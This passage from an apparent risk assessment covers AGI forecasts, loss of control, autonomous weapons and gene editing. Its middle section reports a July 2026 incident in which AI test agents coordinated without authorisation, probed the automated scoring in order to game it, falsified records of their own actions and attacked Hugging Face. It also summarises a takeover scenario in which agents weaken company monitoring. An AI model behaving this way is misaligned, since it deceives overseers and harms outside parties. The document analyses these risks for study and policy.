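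The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, and superforecasters said 2047. It would be easy to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, but it assumes that AGI arrives at all. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall probability:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% by 2050

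On the same reckoning, the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

There are good reasons to think these dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what length of software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Length was measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert in the survey predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

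In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast were off by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035, but a pattern found in short forecasts may not hold for longer ones. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an earlier 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert, found that all five had come to expect AGI sooner and that none seemed especially reliable.

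### Loss of control

For loss of control to kill people on a vast scale, five things have to happen.

1. Developers build AGI.
2. They let it run long projects with little supervision.
3. Some of these systems have harmful aims that the developers neither intended nor noticed.
4. Those systems get beyond human control, and people fail to stop them.
5. A large share of humanity dies as a result.

The second step is likely if AGI is useful, since a system that needs constant checking saves little labour. The third step can lead to the fourth because almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. Participants at the Capitol roundtable warned that, for this reason, AI trained to reach goals in a competitive market might deceive people or avoid shutdown. They expected a sustained pattern of behaviour that would be hard to detect or interrupt, not a single dramatic error.

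In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR imagines one way the fourth step might happen, in which agents inside an AI company start running unauthorised copies of themselves. They weaken the company's security and monitoring, then draw newer and more capable models into the group. The company keeps handing more of its work to the agents, until they control the development of future AI. By then governments and armies may depend on the same systems.

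Sceptics doubt different steps in the argument. Some doubt the first two, or at least their speed. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, which factories and offices took decades to absorb, so people will have time to correct mistakes before they depend on it. Others expect AGI but think developers will learn to detect harmful aims. A third group accepts that control might fail somewhere but expects the first serious accident to provoke a response. On the fifth step, a reader of Cotra's essay asked what means the agents would have of killing people. The question is fair, because her essay explains how AI might gain power more fully than what would follow.

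### What the Hugging Face attack showed

The July 2026 attack is the best-documented case of AI agents pursuing an unintended aim together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking skills, each meant to work alone. Many were mistakenly given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, although they recognised that this was outside their task.

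For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying records of the agents' behavior. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful attempts.

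This is real evidence for parts of the loss-of-control argument. The agents had an aim their developer hadn't intended, they cooperated without anyone asking them to, and the barriers between them failed. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps, because the agents' aim was to pass a test. The summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

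The investigation also does not show how common such behaviour is. The 1,200 were a small share of the agents OpenAI launched, but many of the others may never have come across the messages. Wijk and colleagues had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data came almost entirely from one week, but OpenAI has said that unauthorised messaging began in May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. Their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

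Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a scale for that distance, so she is expressing alarm more than measuring anything. She also predicts, more specifically, that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be capable of setting up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. People can check this forecast, at least if the company looks for such an operation and publishes what it finds.

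One reader suggested that the agents weren't rogue and were only trying very hard to complete their task. That may be right, but it's only partly reassuring. People can lose control of a system that has no malice, and one that will break into another company to improve its test score could do great harm while pursuing a more ambitious goal. Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet. If that would have worked, the attack reflects the company's haste as much as its models' behavior.

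### Misuse, concentrated power and competition

A terrorist could misuse an obedient AI that has no aims of its own. For deliberate misuse to cause a catastrophe, someone must want mass death, and AI must give them an ability they lacked. The developer's safeguards must also fail, the attacker must manage the practical work, and the weapon must do its damage before the response can contain it. Participants at the Capitol roundtable were most worried about biological weapons, because an AI that speeds up drug research could also help a novice do work that used to need long training.

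Sceptics mostly reject the idea that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Obtaining materials is also difficult, as is delicate laboratory work, which a chatbot can't do. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if language models reached certain scores on tests of relevant skills, so they saw a lack of knowledge as part of the obstacle.

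Concentration of power also requires AI that obeys, but here it obeys a government or a company. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. If AI could replace enough of them, and its controller had a lead that rivals couldn't close, the usual checks on power might fail. Sceptics doubt that any lead would last. The roundtable's China specialists pointed out that Beijing puts more weight on spreading good-enough AI through the economy than on reaching AGI first, and that the advantage may go to whoever uses AI best.

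*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP experts' forecasts of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, are currently classed that way. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four will be by 2040. A survey that counts only deaths would not include this risk, because the change could happen without any.

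Competition does its damage by making the other dangers more likely. A company that fears its rivals may shorten its tests or give AI agents more freedom. This happens only if caution takes time, rivals won't slow down too, and no regulator holds them all to the same standard. Sceptics reply that customers punish companies that sell unreliable products. That is a good answer for faults customers can see, but not for an AI system's hidden aim that surfaces years later.

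The roundtable's participants thought companies, more than governments, were driving the race. They distinguished conflict *over* AI, such as a state acting to cut off a rival's chips, from conflict *through* AI, such as an automated cyber operation that a rival mistakes for the start of a war. They rejected a government "Manhattan Project" for AGI as infeasible and possibly counterproductive. The Federation of American Scientists instead suggests measures that would be useful no matter when AGI arrives, including war games, independent testing and a secure way for companies to report incidents.

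It gives no probabilities. The roughly 80 participants spoke on condition that nobody would be quoted by name. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted and helped fund the event.

### The UN Council of Presidents panel

A council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly convened the best-known panel on AGI. In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, the futurist David Wood (writing as dw2, 2025) likens the council to Britain's House of Lords. At a 2024 meeting in Seoul, the council's members called for a group of AGI experts to advise the Assembly.

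Nine people served. Jerome Glenn, who runs a futures research organisation called the Millennium Project, was the chair. The others were:

- Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both computer scientists;
- Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who invests in AGI safety;
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance;
- Joon Ho Kwak, of South Korea's AI safety institute;
- Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria's representative in a UNESCO group on AI ethics;
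- Renan Araujo and José Jaime Villalobos, who both specialise in the international governance of AI.

*Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch edition of UNCPGA's report, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on most cognitive tasks. All nine contributors thought it might arrive within the decade. The terms of reference describe a more demanding standard, an AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems.

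The difference matters more now than it did in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), an update for the council, divides AGI into three stages. Some people think the first, which is close to the panel's own definition, already exists. Glenn expects the second, in which AI rewrites its own code to improve itself, in two to five years. The third is a transition to superintelligence beyond human control. Much of what the panel feared belongs to the later stages, so evidence that the first stage has arrived wouldn't show that the worst dangers have arrived too.

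The panel hoped for cures for cancer, personalised medicine and teaching, an end to poverty, and help with climate change. It cites no evidence for these. It then names six outcomes to prevent:

- an irreversible loss of human oversight;
- weapons of mass destruction, including swarms of autonomous weapons;
- attacks on critical infrastructure;
- concentrated power, inequality and instability;
- existential catastrophe;
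- the loss of AGI's benefits through poor management.

The first and fifth overlap a good deal, and the last is a cost of failure more than a separate danger.

The panel gives reasons but no probabilities. For loss of control, it cites experiments in which models deceived people, acted to preserve themselves or detected that they were being tested. It then describes what AGI "could" or "might" do, without indicating whether the members had 1% or 50% in mind. The nine members share a sense of urgency, but they didn't reach it independently, since the terms of reference had told them to stress the urgency of the subject, and no prominent sceptic was on the panel.

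Its main recommendation is a special session of the General Assembly on AGI. The session would consider an observatory to track progress and warn governments, a certification system, a treaty with risk tiers and red lines, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency, perhaps like the one for nuclear energy. The passage on certification only repeats an earlier point about urgency and does not specify what inspectors would certify. Glenn mentions alignment with human values and non-deceptive behaviour, but certification would be only as reliable as the tests for these properties.

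The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). A year later, Glenn was still proposing that member states request the special session.

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has a broader membership, found the subject harder to agree on. In an account included in Glenn's update, Bengio wrote that most members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and human rights, and that both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted discussing loss of control because it was hypothetical. Even so, when the panel published its report, his co-chair, Maria Ressa, spoke of risks to "our species" in a United Nations press release.

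### LEAP's estimates of catastrophe

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about major risks to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
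|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both rows are conditional forecasts, so a headline saying that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe would leave out the condition that makes the number so high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

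The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. These estimates indirectly test the hope that AGI would protect people from other dangers. With rapid progress, subtracting the 10% risk from AI leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, if the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5%. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the panel doesn't seem to expect rapid progress to make other dangers much smaller.

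Respondents thought less severe harm was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, a threshold that one airliner crash could meet. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

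They also expected losses from cybercrime to grow from the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The median expert forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the spread in the estimates comes from definitions. The same panel gave LEAP's 62% and 10% figures, but for events that differ in scale by a factor of about 16 million, counting only deaths. The MIT-led Delphi study's figures are also high in large part because of its threshold. Assumptions about speed explain another part of the spread, as the two rows of LEAP's table show.

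The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can give AI the aims they intend, and whether society would respond in time. On the second question, the median expert in LEAP gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block or restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This can be read as a sign that governments will act, or that they will act too late, since the models had already been released. For the same reason, the order didn't count as a restriction on initial release.

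The five steps to loss of control show how such disagreements compound. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2100 | Optimist | Pessimist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AGI | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| They let it run long projects with little supervision | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Some systems have harmful aims that nobody notices | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
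| Those systems escape control and people fail to stop them | 15% | 45% | 3 |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

Multiplying down each column gives the overall probability:

Optimist: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.2 ≈ 0.25%

Pessimist: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 9.1%

The optimist and the pessimist never differ by more than a factor of three on any step, yet the pessimist's overall estimate is 36 times the optimist's. Real disagreements can be larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. A difference of about 2.8 times at each of five steps would be enough to produce that gap.

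Agreement on one step therefore leaves most of the disagreement in place. If the optimist fully accepted the pessimist's estimate for the fourth step, where they are furthest apart, the optimist's total would rise only to about 0.76%. But a single piece of evidence can affect several steps. If the Hugging Face attack led the optimist to raise the second, third and fourth probabilities by half each, these moderate increases would together more than triple the total, to 0.85%.

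A chain like this can easily count the same chance twice. If the optimist's 15% for escaping control already allowed for the chance that AI has no harmful aims, multiplying it by the 20% above would make the total too low. The chain also covers only one route, so an estimate of the full risk from AI also has to include misuse and war.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. Someone who splits the scenario into ten steps and never feels confident enough to give any step more than 90% can't reach an overall probability above 35%, whatever the evidence. Listing the separate causes of a disaster tends to raise people's estimates, while splitting one cause into successive steps can lower them. Panel members should give an overall probability before they see the steps, then explain any difference between that number and the product of their step probabilities.

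## Weighing autonomous weapons

Most of the track record of autonomous weapons comes from minefields and guns that defend warships, while much of the dispute concerns newer weapons that search for targets on land, where civilians live. Experts also disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to leave killing to a machine, a question that no track record can settle.

### From activation to strike

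*Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, points out that every autonomous weapon depends on a target profile, the stored pattern that triggers a strike. For an anti-tank weapon, the profile might be a vehicle of a certain size with a hot engine and tracks. Engineers write the profile, possibly years before anyone uses the weapon. A commander then chooses an area and a period, and somebody activates the weapon, which then fires at whatever matches the profile.

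On a warship, an operator usually watches and can cancel an attack. A loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, may lose contact with its operator, and then nobody can call it back.

Human judgement therefore matters most in the decision to activate the weapon. The ICRC argues that every strike is an attack that began at activation, because that was the last moment when a person had to judge whether it was lawful. On this view, the commander must consider in advance every strike the weapon could make within its area while it is active. A commander can feasibly do this for a gun covering empty sea for ten minutes, but hardly for a drone searching a town for two days.

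US forces used a different kind of system, Palantir's target-recommendation software Maven, in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports partly blame outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

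A person makes the final decision to strike with Maven, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Investigators can ask what that person knew and whether they checked it. With an autonomous weapon, there might be nobody who approved that particular strike. But this difference can become small when a person has to approve targets quickly. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and an officer who had to approve them at that rate would add very little judgement.

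### Speed, safety for soldiers and precision

There is good evidence that autonomous weapons can be useful when people would react too slowly. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to identify it, aim and fire. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons for this purpose. Speed is a much weaker reason to let a drone choose which parked lorry to attack.

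The second benefit is that fewer of a country's own soldiers are at risk. Most of this comes from taking the person out of the vehicle, which remote control already does. Autonomy also lets a drone keep operating when an enemy jams its radio link, and lets one person run many drones. Both are useful, but it's hard to say how many more soldiers' lives they save than remote control alone. Leaders who expect few casualties on their own side may also be more willing to fight.

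Better precision is the most disputed benefit. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that these weapons could significantly reduce harm, but he offered no data. The ICRC counters in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that today's most high-tech wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. This isn't strong evidence either, because people chose most of the targets in those wars.

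Two accidents with air defences provide evidence for and against giving software more control over weapons. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's instruments showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software would probably not have made that mistake. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after the system classified both aircraft as missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software.

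Whether autonomous strikes have lower error rates than human ones depends on the task and the conditions. Making this comparison for a particular weapon would require both error rates under similar conditions, and armies rarely publish either.

### Mistakes, blame and escalation

A weapon that performs well on a test range can still be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose it recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with ten tanks and no civilians, it will hit about ten tanks and nothing else. In a district with ten tanks and 1,000 tractors, lorries and buses, it will hit about ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles. Its error rates are the same in both places, but in the district about half its strikes are mistakes. This is a good reason for the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians.

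Some legal distinctions are also hard to express as a profile. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again. The bus may be a lawful target when the commander activates the weapon and an unlawful one when the weapon fires. People change status even faster, since a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once.

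When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be unclear who is responsible. The commander may have had no reason to expect the strike, the programmer may have finished work years earlier, and the manufacturer can say that the army misused the product. Prosecutors usually have to prove that a war criminal acted with intent or knowledge, and perhaps nobody involved had either. Diplomats have agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but that doesn't identify the person to blame. The ICRC's view that commanders must answer for every foreseeable strike would help, but it doesn't cover strikes that nobody could have foreseen.

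Accidental escalation could do far more damage. Suppose two hostile states each have border drones that return fire automatically. If one drone mistook a flare for a shot and fired, the other side's drones would respond, and both states would lose aircraft before any officer noticed, even though every drone had followed its instructions. Financial markets had a milder version of this in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Two enemy armies have no shared operator that can pause them both, and neither can test its weapons against the other's real software.

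*The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) includes military AI among the drivers of global catastrophic risk. A false alarm between nuclear powers is probably the most plausible way for autonomous weapons to cause a catastrophe on that scale.

Small groups could also use these weapons cheaply and in large numbers. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warns that criminals and armed groups can easily buy or even build some of them. NPR also reports a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. The figure shows how deadly cheap drones already are, but people were still guiding them, so it doesn't measure the effect of autonomy. Autonomy would remove the need for pilots. To launch 1,000 drones at once, a group now has to find and train hundreds of people, any of whom might refuse or talk to the police, but with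 autonomous drones it might need only a dozen.

### One fault across a whole fleet

An assessor can't judge from an error rate alone how bad the worst day could be. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 separate decisions to strike over a year, with a 1% chance of error each time. Now suppose 1,000 drones running the same software each make one strike in a single operation. The software has one fault, which is triggered by conditions that occur on 1% of days. On those days every drone hits the wrong target, and on all other days every strike is correct. In both cases, any given strike has a 1% chance of being wrong.

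| 1,000 strikes, each with a 1% chance of error | One operator, separate errors | Fleet with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Effectively zero | 1% |

The averages are the same, so expected loss hides the difference, which is in the spread. For n strikes with error probability p, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two strikes, the standard deviation of the number of wrong strikes is

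√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ] ).

This comes to about 3 with no correlation and about 100 with perfect correlation. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives about 32, ten times the figure for independent errors.

A shared fault is also harder to find than the operator's mistakes. Those would appear steadily through the year, and a superior could investigate after the first few. An army could run 100 full exercises with the fleet and still have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the fault. In a war, the fault would no longer occur only by chance, because an enemy who discovered which false signal confused the drones would send it every day.

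The example exaggerates the contrast. Human errors are correlated too, since a hundred pilots with the same out-of-date map may all bomb the same wrong building. And engineers who find a software fault can correct it in every drone at once, whereas nobody can retrain a thousand soldiers overnight. But the worst case depends on how many strikes happen before anyone notices the fault. If a commander had to check the results after every 20 strikes, the same fault would cause about 20 mistaken strikes instead of 1,000. The limit would have to apply to the whole fleet, because a limit of one strike per drone would still allow all 1,000.

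### Three official assessments

The Defense Science Board has been the official panel most favourable to autonomy. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, both for its military value and to stay ahead of adversaries who would also use it. The study covered logistics and cyber defence as well as weapons, and judged autonomy by its usefulness on a mission, for instance where decisions must be very fast or communications are unreliable. It also discussed trust at length, since troops will leave a system switched off if they distrust it and won't notice its failures if they trust it too much. The study was a sensible engineering assessment, but it gave no probability of a disaster, and because the Board advises only the US Department of Defense, it had little reason to consider harm to anyone else.

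The International Committee of the Red Cross judges autonomous weapons by legal tests and one moral limit. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, for a limited time and away from civilians.

It doesn't estimate probabilities and seems to distrust them. Its position paper argues that if commanders can predict a complex swarm only through probability distributions, the swarm is likely to be indiscriminate and therefore already illegal. As it stands, this argument would also apply to artillery shells, which land according to a probability distribution. A better version would be that a gunner knows roughly how widely shells scatter, while the user of a swarm that learns during use may not know the distribution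 at all.

The third body is the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), which spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. It works by consensus, but its members represent governments, so its text reflects what every government will accept more than what the evidence supports. It too relied on legal tests. Its *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit using these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes.

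The group adopted a weaker report in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An assessor would need the last four to find a shared fault before a war or explain one afterwards. The report kept the requirement for human control, but states interpret it differently. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant human control.

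None of the three estimated how many people would die with autonomous weapons and how many without them. The MIT-led Delphi study estimated the probability of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks together, with no separate figure for autonomous weapons.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The group's report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that has already produced a ban on blinding lasers. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to start developing rules. The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

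Most governments wanted more than this. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

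*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of talks. At about 2:00 a.m., it called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

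The decision therefore leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding or include any prohibitions, whether weapons may target people, and how much control a human must keep. Russia or the United States could still veto the result in 2028. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because after more than ten years of talks governments have agreed to write an instrument but not on its purpose.

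### Harm to one side, benefit to the other

A weapon that kills enemy soldiers is doing what its makers intended, unlike a gene therapy that causes cancer. An assessor therefore has to decide whether those soldiers' deaths count as harm. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so a lawyer might count only civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or been wounded. Someone concerned with total loss of life would count everyone. If greater accuracy spared some civilians but killed more combatants, it could reduce harm by the first count and increase it by the second.

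The benefits also go mainly to one side. A drone that lets one army advance without losing soldiers increases the other army's losses. Whether the world gains depends on who is fighting and why, and a panel of weapons engineers has no special expertise in judging that.

A state's restraint also depends on its rivals, much as a cautious AGI developer's does. Suppose two rival states each value being the only one with autonomous weapons at 4 points, neither having them at 3, both having them at 2 and being the only one without them at 1. Each state gains a point by deploying them, whatever the other does, so both deploy them and get 2 points each. They would have had 3 each if neither had deployed them.

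A treaty could get both states to the better outcome if each could check that the other was complying. Checking would be difficult, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that early bans work, but armies gave up little when they accepted it. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a less encouraging precedent. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

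Armies have reasons to accept some limits on autonomous weapons even if their rivals don't. An army wants weapons that it can switch off and that don't shoot down its own pilots, so rules requiring these features are probably the easiest to agree on.

### Whether delegated killing is wrong in itself

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if they worked perfectly. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "a moral red line that we cannot cross", and that better technology can't fix the problem. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* sets out the main grounds for this view: people lose their agency over the use of force, victims lose their dignity because no human has considered whether they should die, and the sense of moral responsibility for killing weakens.

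The reply is that people in danger care more about the results than the principle. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in taking a town and autonomous weapons would kill three. Anyone who rules out the weapons on principle has to accept seven more deaths. Soldiers also kill from fear or revenge, and a gunner who shells a position beyond the horizon doesn't consider each victim either.

Opponents can answer that a soldier may show mercy or refuse an unlawful order, and a machine can't do either out of conscience. That is true and important, but it is partly another argument about results, because any lives saved by mercy should show up in the number of deaths. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on that number, so it would still apply if the weapons killed only three civilians, or none.

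The ICRC's own proposal fits the argument from dignity poorly. It would ban weapons that target people but allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, which have crews. A sailor killed by a weapon that identifies ships by their shape receives no more individual consideration than a soldier killed by one that identifies people by theirs. The legal case for the distinction is stronger, because a tank remains a military target far more reliably than a person does.

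A panel can separate the two kinds of objection by asking each member whether they would still oppose a weapon that had been shown to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Members who would still oppose it are setting a moral limit that no error rate will change. The others are predicting that the weapons will perform badly, and evidence from testing and use could prove them wrong.

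## Weighing gene editing

Doctors already use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease, but the same tool could change an embryo and all its descendants, or most of the mosquitoes in a region. Regulators treat somatic editing, which patients don't pass on to their children, as ordinary medicine. Expert panels have set conditions for heritable editing, but nobody has shown they can meet those conditions. Panels have also advised testing gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, one stage at a time.

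### How CRISPR changes DNA

CRISPR uses an RNA guide that matches a stretch of about 20 DNA letters and a protein, usually Cas9, that cuts both strands of the DNA there. The cell then repairs the break, usually by rejoining the ends and gaining or losing a few letters, which is often enough to disable a gene. If researchers also supply a DNA template, the cell sometimes copies it into the gap. Base editing, a newer method, chemically changes a single letter without cutting both strands.

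Cas9 can cut in the wrong place. An exact second match is unlikely, because there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-letter sequences and only about 6.2 billion places in the human genome where one could start, counting both strands. But Cas9 sometimes tolerates a few wrong letters, and about 32,600 sequences differ from a given guide by three letters or fewer. It also needs two Gs beside the target, which chance would put at one place in 16. If DNA were random, the expected number of near matches would be

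(6.2 × 10⁹ ÷ 4²⁰) × 32,600 ÷ 16 ≈ 11.5.

Real DNA is repetitive, so some guides have many more near matches than this, but Cas9 never cuts most of them. Researchers can list the likely off-target sites in advance, test them and choose a safer guide.

Even when the cut is in the right place, the cell may lose thousands of letters of DNA or join pieces of different chromosomes, and a test that reads only the DNA close to the cut can miss this.

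Editing may also change only some cells, which is hard to detect in an embryo. If 20% of the cells are unedited and a clinic tests five, the chance that all five look correctly edited is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A mixture matters much less in blood, where the edited cells only have to make enough healthy haemoglobin.

### Somatic editing and the sickle cell trial

In sickle cell disease, faulty haemoglobin makes red blood cells stiff and curved, so they block small vessels and cause crises of severe pain. The treatment exa-cel, which Vertex sells as Casgevy, restores production of fetal haemoglobin, which the sickle mutation doesn't affect, and leaves the faulty gene unchanged. The review *CRISPR Technology* explains that exa-cel disrupts a switch for another gene, BCL11A, which normally stops the body from making fetal haemoglobin after infancy. Technicians edit the patient's own blood stem cells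 in a laboratory, and doctors return them after clearing the bone marrow with the drug busulfan.

In *Exagamglogene Autotemcel for Severe Sickle Cell Disease*, Frangoul, Locatelli and colleagues reported results for 44 patients aged 12 to 35 who had each had at least two severe crises in each of the previous two years. Of the 30 whom doctors had followed for long enough, 29 went at least 12 months without a severe crisis, and all 30 went at least that long without going to hospital for one.

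The trial had no control group, but the result is too strong for that to matter much. Even if half of such patients would have improved without treatment, the chance of at least 29 successes in 30 would be about 1 in 35 million. In a later analysis of 46 patients with longer follow-up, the treatment had eliminated crises in 90%, according to the review *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies*.

No patient in the original trial developed cancer, but with 44 patients the true rate could be as high as about 7%, and the median follow-up was only 19 months. The known harms came mainly from the preparation for treatment. One patient died of respiratory failure from Covid-19, 268 days after the infusion. AJMC (2024), a medical news outlet, reports that this patient had pre-existing lung disease and lung damage linked to busulfan.

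Patients have died in other editing trials. One in Beam Therapeutics' sickle cell trial died in 2024 of lung failure that investigators also linked to busulfan. In October 2025 Intellia Therapeutics paused two trials of a treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a misfolded protein damages the heart and nerves, after a patient developed severe liver injury. The patient died the following month. Intellia had treated several hundred people by then, so such an injury appears rare. But the treatment edits liver cells inside the body, where nobody can inspect the cells first or remove them afterwards.

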